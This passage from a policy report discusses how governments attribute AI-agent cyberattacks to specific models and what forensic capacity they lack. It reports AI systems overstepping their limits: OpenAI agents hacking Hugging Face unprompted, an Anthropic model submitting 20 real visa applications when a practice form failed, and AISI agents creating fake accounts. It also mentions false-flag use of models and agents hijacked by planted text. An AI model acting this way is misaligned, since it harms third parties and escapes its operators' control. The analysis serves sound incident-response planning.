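Someone may also choose a Chinese model to leave a false trail. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most likely to imitate a state already known for aggression. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean network addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Misleading investigators by using DeepSeek is even easier, because the model can simply be downloaded.

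### Disclosing early and naming later

Early disclosure lets other victims check their systems for the same intruder. Delay gives investigators time to avoid a mistake and to copy evidence before the attacker deletes it. Governments sometimes stay silent even when they know the culprit. *Can you have it both ways*, an article on unclaimed attacks, discusses two reasons from earlier research, avoiding escalation and protecting intelligence sources, but adds that these don't explain cases in which victims are eager to share what they know.

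A government can often warn other victims before it is sure which model was responsible, because they usually need the attacker's addresses and methods more than a name. Hugging Face announced its intrusion before it could name the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI had received notice of the breach. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

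Taiwan's digital ministry was similarly restrained. CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry confirmed that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had targeted government agencies. According to Lee, it did not name a source for the attacks.

Public exposure may also hurt attackers less than it used to. Bitdefender has publicly described the malware used by a hacking group called SilkParasite. A Lawfare column argues that this would once have been a serious setback, but that the group can now rebuild its tools quickly with AI. This weakens the case for naming an attacker quickly to disrupt its work.

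Naming a model early makes sense when knowing the name protects people. If a model gives dangerous medical advice at one hospital, others need to know which model it is. Silence might then do as much harm as a false alarm, in which case the threshold for naming the model falls to 50%. Officials can also limit what they allege. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of growing cyber capabilities without alleging that anyone had used either against China. Such a statement requires evidence of what the models can do, but not of an attack.

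### Asking another government in private

A government that suspects a foreign model can ask the other government before it says anything publicly. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, propose a procedure for cyberattacks in general:

1. The government that objects shares its complaint privately.
2. The suspected government investigates and reports back, including what it has done to prevent a repeat.
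3. If it shows no good will within a set period, the first government may go public.
4. The accuser provides evidence in proportion to the retaliation it plans.

A joint book by American and Chinese institutes cites a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as one precedent. The two navies had been manoeuvring dangerously around each other's ships, and the agreement gave them private channels for complaints and a yearly review. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since a navy usually knows what its own ships are doing.

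The book describes two obstacles: American officials see little reason to hold back unless China takes private complaints seriously, and Chinese experts say that American accusations come with too little evidence. It also raises the question of what consequences a government should face for countermeasures based on an unproven accusation. Such consequences would make accusers bear more of the harm from their mistakes, which officials may otherwise underestimate.

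In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

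EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not explain who would handle U.S.-China AI alerts or what would happen after one. Staffing matters because the two governments may send people with mismatched roles. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this happening at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

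Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would not have helped during the week when OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible, so the channel should also carry questions from victims, such as whether a particular server name belongs to a Chinese company. A mistaken question does little damage, so a 10% suspicion might be enough to justify asking. But a guilty government could use the question to learn what investigators have found and destroy evidence, so investigators should save their own evidence before asking and reveal as little as they can.

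### Reporting confidence level by level

A government that announces "high confidence" should specify what it is confident about. Suppose investigators are 95% sure which account an attacker used, 80% sure who controlled that account, and 70% sure that this person worked for a particular state. If each figure is conditional on the earlier conclusions being right, the probability that all three conclusions are right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. A headline that reported only the 95% would mislead readers.

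Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, responded to the Hugging Face incident by asking for disclosures that separate confirmed facts, speculation and points that still lack evidence, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. A government could do this by giving a separate answer at each level. For the Hugging Face case, reasonable answers might have looked like this:

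| Question | 16 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI agent carry out the attack? | Yes, high confidence | Yes, high confidence |
| Which company was running it? | Unknown | OpenAI, high confidence |
| Which models were involved? | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, moderate confidence, from OpenAI's account |
| Did a person order the attack? | Unknown | Probably not, moderate confidence, from OpenAI's account |

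The last two answers depend on claims by the company under suspicion, so outside investigators would need to see its transcripts before raising their confidence in those answers. If the company had been Chinese, American officials could have published the second answer while saying that they did not yet know the fourth.

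## What forensic capacity do governments have, and what is missing?

Governments have plans, guidance and some capable staff, but none has publicly shown that it can trace an unexplained attack to the model behind it. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, victims, developers and security firms did the tracing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) linked one attack to particular models, but that attack came from AISI's own agents.

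### What the United States has planned

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns work on AI incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its AI centre. According to the text quoted by Raunak and Cihon, NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in incident response teams' standards, frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities. The plan's one example of a technical capability is "fly-away kits", portable sets of equipment that responders take to a victim's site. For an AI incident, a kit might contain a language model that runs without the internet, samples from known models, and tools for copying a machine's memory.

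There is no public sign that NIST has built such a kit. The government has mostly produced guidance:

| Date | Step | Result for responders |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | An assignment for NIST |
| 14 May 2026 | NIST workshop with more than 400 participants | Two planned projects, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction |
| October 2026 | First formal meeting of the White House's AI task force | An official in charge of designing a reporting process |
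| 16 October 2026 | Ten voluntary practices from NIST and two security agencies | Advice for organisations that train or test AI agents |
| 2 November 2026 | NIST's report on the workshop | A list of future work |

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection as future work more than 15 months after the plan. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The list also includes sharing incident information and deciding which duties fall to developers, deployers and users. It doesn't mention the kits.

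NIST has had a general guide for incident response teams since 2004. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that even the 2025 edition is only for cybersecurity incidents. It would not cover a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, so the second of NIST's two projects is needed.

The ten practices are more concrete. They appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. If an attacker hijacks an agent with planted text, the agent's actions count as instructed. The Hugging Face intrusion qualifies as a control incident, but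 the attacks on South Korean financial companies don't, because people were directing those agents.

One of the practices is for developers to set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and send information, which would help directly with attribution. Hugging Face could have used such channels in July to send every large developer the server name from its records. But the practices are voluntary, and they don't resolve a problem that Somani and colleagues warned about in 2025, the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Under the new guidance, each organisation should set its own severity scores, so officials still have no shared scale for deciding whom to alert. The guidance lists severity scores among the subjects that need more work.

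The definition of a control incident isn't settled. NSA (2026) describes control incidents as having real-world impacts, whereas the guidance includes events that affect nobody outside the company. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July fits the guidance's definition, but an official relying on NSA's summary might not have expected a report of it.

The process for reporting incidents to the White House task force is also unfinished. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case that led the task force to demand immediate disclosure. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic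 reported the incident, even though the website belonged to the government. The task force has since asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for such reports.

CISA, the agency that normally helps companies recover from cyberattacks, has had little visible role in the task force. Geller (2026) noted its absence at the start of October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that without CISA the task force could stumble in its work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA did help write the ten practices, so the government hasn't entirely excluded it from work on AI incidents.

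### What other governments have

AISI is mainly a research organisation. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a team studying criminal misuse with the Home Office. Its response to an attack by its own agents shows skill at reconstructing an incident when it has complete logs and knows which models were involved, but doesn't show that it could start from a third party's server and work out whose agent had accessed it.

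The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers, but it had about 125 staff for all its work in 2025. Questions sent weeks after an incident can help a regulator check what went wrong, but they come too late for triage. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published an incident response handbook, which Raunak and Cihon list as an existing resource. As with the American guidance, its publication doesn't show that anyone has used it successfully.

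National cyber agencies have years of practice handling intrusions but little public record of identifying the AI models involved. Experienced private investigators also find this hard, as the July attack on Taiwan's government systems showed.

The Future Society, an advocacy group that works on AI emergencies, says governments have almost none of the playbooks and coordination channels for AI that they have for cyberattacks and nuclear threats. It adds that reporting incidents is different from responding to them, and that no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The group has an interest in stressing the gap, and the October guidance has narrowed it slightly. But the group is right to distinguish reporting from response, because an agency can receive a perfect report and still have nobody who knows how to act on it.

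### What the work requires

The table lists what a government would need, judging by the incidents so far and by what governments have published about their own abilities.

| Requirement | Who comes closest | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A current reference set of models | Researchers and security companies | An official collection that somebody updates with each release |
| Access to unreleased checkpoints | Their developers, and AI institutes for some models | Access to internal prototypes |
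| Agreed log formats | Nobody | A common way to record an agent's actions and sources |
| A secure place to analyse evidence | Cyber agencies, police and developers | A site that victims and developers both trust |
| Staff on call | Cyber agencies and large companies | AI specialists on the same rota |
| Rules for custody of evidence | Police, for disks and network logs | Rules for transcripts, checkpoints and harnesses |
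| Exercises | RAND and In-Q-Tel, with discussion exercises | A timed test of tracing an unknown agent |

A reference set would cost little to start. Bruckner's one-word test used about 1,200 answers per model, so covering 165 models would take roughly 200,000 very short queries. Keeping the set current and including models that outsiders can't query would be harder. AI institutes test some models before release, but they may never see an internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. To include such models, a government would need developers to provide samples of the models' output or run the comparison themselves.

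Logs are a harder problem because nobody can create them after an incident. Two professional incident responders describe the difficulties in abstracts from the May workshop, in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. James Perry of CrowdStrike calls AI infrastructure short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. This presumably means the checkpoint, settings, instructions and tools that investigators need to recreate the situation. Even then, the model may act differently, so investigators must repeat the run many times to see how often the harm recurs.

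CISA similarly advises federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack comes, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026). The guidance concerns ordinary computer logs, but it is just as useful to ask whether an agent's transcript could be used in an attack investigation.

Custody means recording who has held a piece of evidence and showing that nobody has changed it. A police officer can seal a laptop in a bag, but a checkpoint may stay on the developer's machines, where the developer's staff can alter it. Investigators could hash the checkpoint and transcripts on the first day so that they could detect any later change, but the hash wouldn't show whether somebody had already edited the files.

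*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents advice from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel recommends that an organisation's policy cover nine topics, including triage, custody, how to reproduce an incident, who makes decisions, and when to watch an attacker instead of stopping them. Its most useful advice is that every system needs a short-term containment plan, because finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. A hospital, for example, could plan to switch its assistant to a simpler program, and do so without first identifying the faulty model. This advice still applies, although In-Q-Tel published the guidebook in 2024, before the recent agent incidents.

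Brennen also reports that 95% of the 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis involved no attacker. The analysis used press reports from 1988 to 2021, so it is weak evidence about today's hacking agents, but it is a reason not to train responders only on intrusions.

Keeping one specialist available at all times takes at least four people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. Allowing for holidays and illness raises that to about five, so covering both network forensics and AI models takes about ten. The Hugging Face intrusion took place largely over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

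Exercises would show whether any of this works. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-plays about fictional AI failures, and Somani and colleagues want developers to practise their escalation procedures regularly. Discussion exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but they can't measure whether a team can trace a model. To test that, a government could have a harmless agent attack a closed copy of a company's network, give investigators only the victim's records, and time how long they take to reach the right developer. It could also hide the answer from developers to test how quickly they search their logs.

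### AI tools that refuse to help, or help too confidently

Human investigators can't read millions of words of transcripts quickly, so forensic teams will also need AI models. The best-known models may refuse to help, as Hugging Face found when its analysts had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The hosted models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The company estimates, without a measured comparison, that GLM-5.2 did in hours what would usually take days, which is believable for such a long log.

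Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That is right, because a filter that lets through anyone who claims to be investigating would also let attackers through.

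Providers could instead give vetted responders accounts with weaker filters. This would let responders use the strongest models, but anyone who stole one of these accounts would get a powerful hacking tool. The evidence would also still go to an outside company, possibly the one whose agent did the damage. A government team should therefore have a local model ready, and use hosted models for evidence it can safely share.

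Even a model that complies with investigators' requests can mislead them. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can reconstruct where an agent got a piece of information. They used records of agents doing errands in a simulated bank. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and recorded the number's source as "in-3". An investigator would want to know where such a number came from, because it might have been in the customer's request or in text a fraudster had planted.

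The records support two different findings:

1. The bill contains the account number. Anyone can check this by searching the log.
2. The agent cited the bill. This requires a table showing that "in-3" is the agent's label for the bill.

The answer to the second question is the set of earlier records that contain the number and were cited by the agent. Without the table, nobody can work out from the labels which records the agent cited.

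Yun and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, about 64 cases, with and without the table. Without the table, the only justified answer in 28 of the cases was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Results in the 28 cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: said the evidence was insufficient | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: gave an unsupported answer | 26 | 21 |
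| Unsupported answers that happened to be correct | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: gave a correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |

Over all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of correct answers Sonnet gave only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of answers that the evidence justified from 26 to 49. Because Sonnet was good at guessing, a test that checked only for correct answers would have suggested that the table hardly mattered.

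Asking a second model for confirmation doesn't solve this. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct answer even though the evidence couldn't support it. With the table, each model still gave 15 unjustified answers in the 64 cases. A simple program that searched for the account number and looked up the label made no mistakes with or without the table.

The study covered only one simulated environment and no human investigators. The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. Both models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and newer models with reasoning would probably do better. But the exact error rates don't affect the main lesson, which is that a correct answer doesn't prove the model found evidence for it.

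Sonnet's unsupported answers were right 22 times out of 26 (about 85%), which is good enough to decide which record to examine first but not to accuse anybody. A sensible procedure is to have the model search the logs and name the exact record behind each claim, then check as many of those claims as possible with an ordinary program. Developers also have to preserve the tables of labels, which is a small but specific requirement for any common log format.

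### Where the team should sit

A government could put a specialist team inside its AI institute. The institute's staff already know how models behave, have test accounts with many developers, and could maintain the reference set as part of their normal work. They would also be the best people to rerun a faulty medical assistant and check whether other versions share the fault. But researchers aren't used to being on call, and much of an institute's access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of developers, who might share less if the institute could later investigate them.

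The institute may also have caused the incident. If GitHub had asked the British government in July whose agent was creating fake accounts, a forensic team within AISI would have been investigating its own colleagues. To its credit, AISI published a report on its mistakes, but it was still reporting on itself. In such a case the institute should search its logs at once, because it may recognise its own agent in minutes, and then hand the investigation to somebody else, ideally agreed on beforehand.

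A cyber agency that borrows AI experts already receives calls from victims, knows how to preserve evidence, and can trace servers and accounts. These skills have mattered more than knowledge of models so far, in the Hugging Face case and in the criminal attacks where investigators found open servers. Robert Saul, who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, argues in NIST's workshop material that responding to AI incidents follows the same planning cycle with new kinds of assets, and is not a new discipline. If he is right, a cyber agency needs only to add some AI specialists.

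Saul also points out that the engineers who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response. Borrowed experts would lack the same experience unless they had trained with the agency, and they might be unavailable when every other agency wants them. A cyber agency is also poorly suited to an incident with no intrusion, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

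In the United States, CISA is the obvious agency for this work, but it is short of staff and influence. It lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report recommending that the government treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. That would give CISA a formal relationship with AI developers, but not the specialists to make use of it. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony on recent cyber incidents to two House subcommittees, asks Congress more generally to strengthen the country's institutions. The NSA has its own AI security centre and probably more technical skill than CISA, but a hospital or a foreign company may hesitate to give its records to an intelligence agency.

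The remaining option is to hire independent investigators such as METR. They don't report to the developer or to the institute whose test went wrong, so they can contradict either, as METR's reviewers did about why the agents acted as they did in the Hugging Face case. But OpenAI decided which dates those reviewers could examine, and they arrived after the emergency was over. Few organisations can do this work, and they often depend on developers for access to models.

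If the government hired the investigators and set the scope of their work, a developer couldn't exclude an embarrassing period from the review. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's rules don't require such investigations, and that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below their reporting threshold. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve. Without them, the logs might be gone before investigators arrive.

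The cyber agency seems the best choice to lead during an attack, as long as some AI specialists work there permanently and share its rota. The AI institute would keep the reference set, arrange access to models and lead when a malfunction causes harm without an intrusion. Independent investigators would lead from the start if a government test might be the source, and would otherwise take over once the immediate danger had passed. Officials would have to practise the handovers because this arrangement involves more organisations. A small country that could not afford all three could keep its cyber agency on call and arrange to borrow a larger ally's reference set and specialists.
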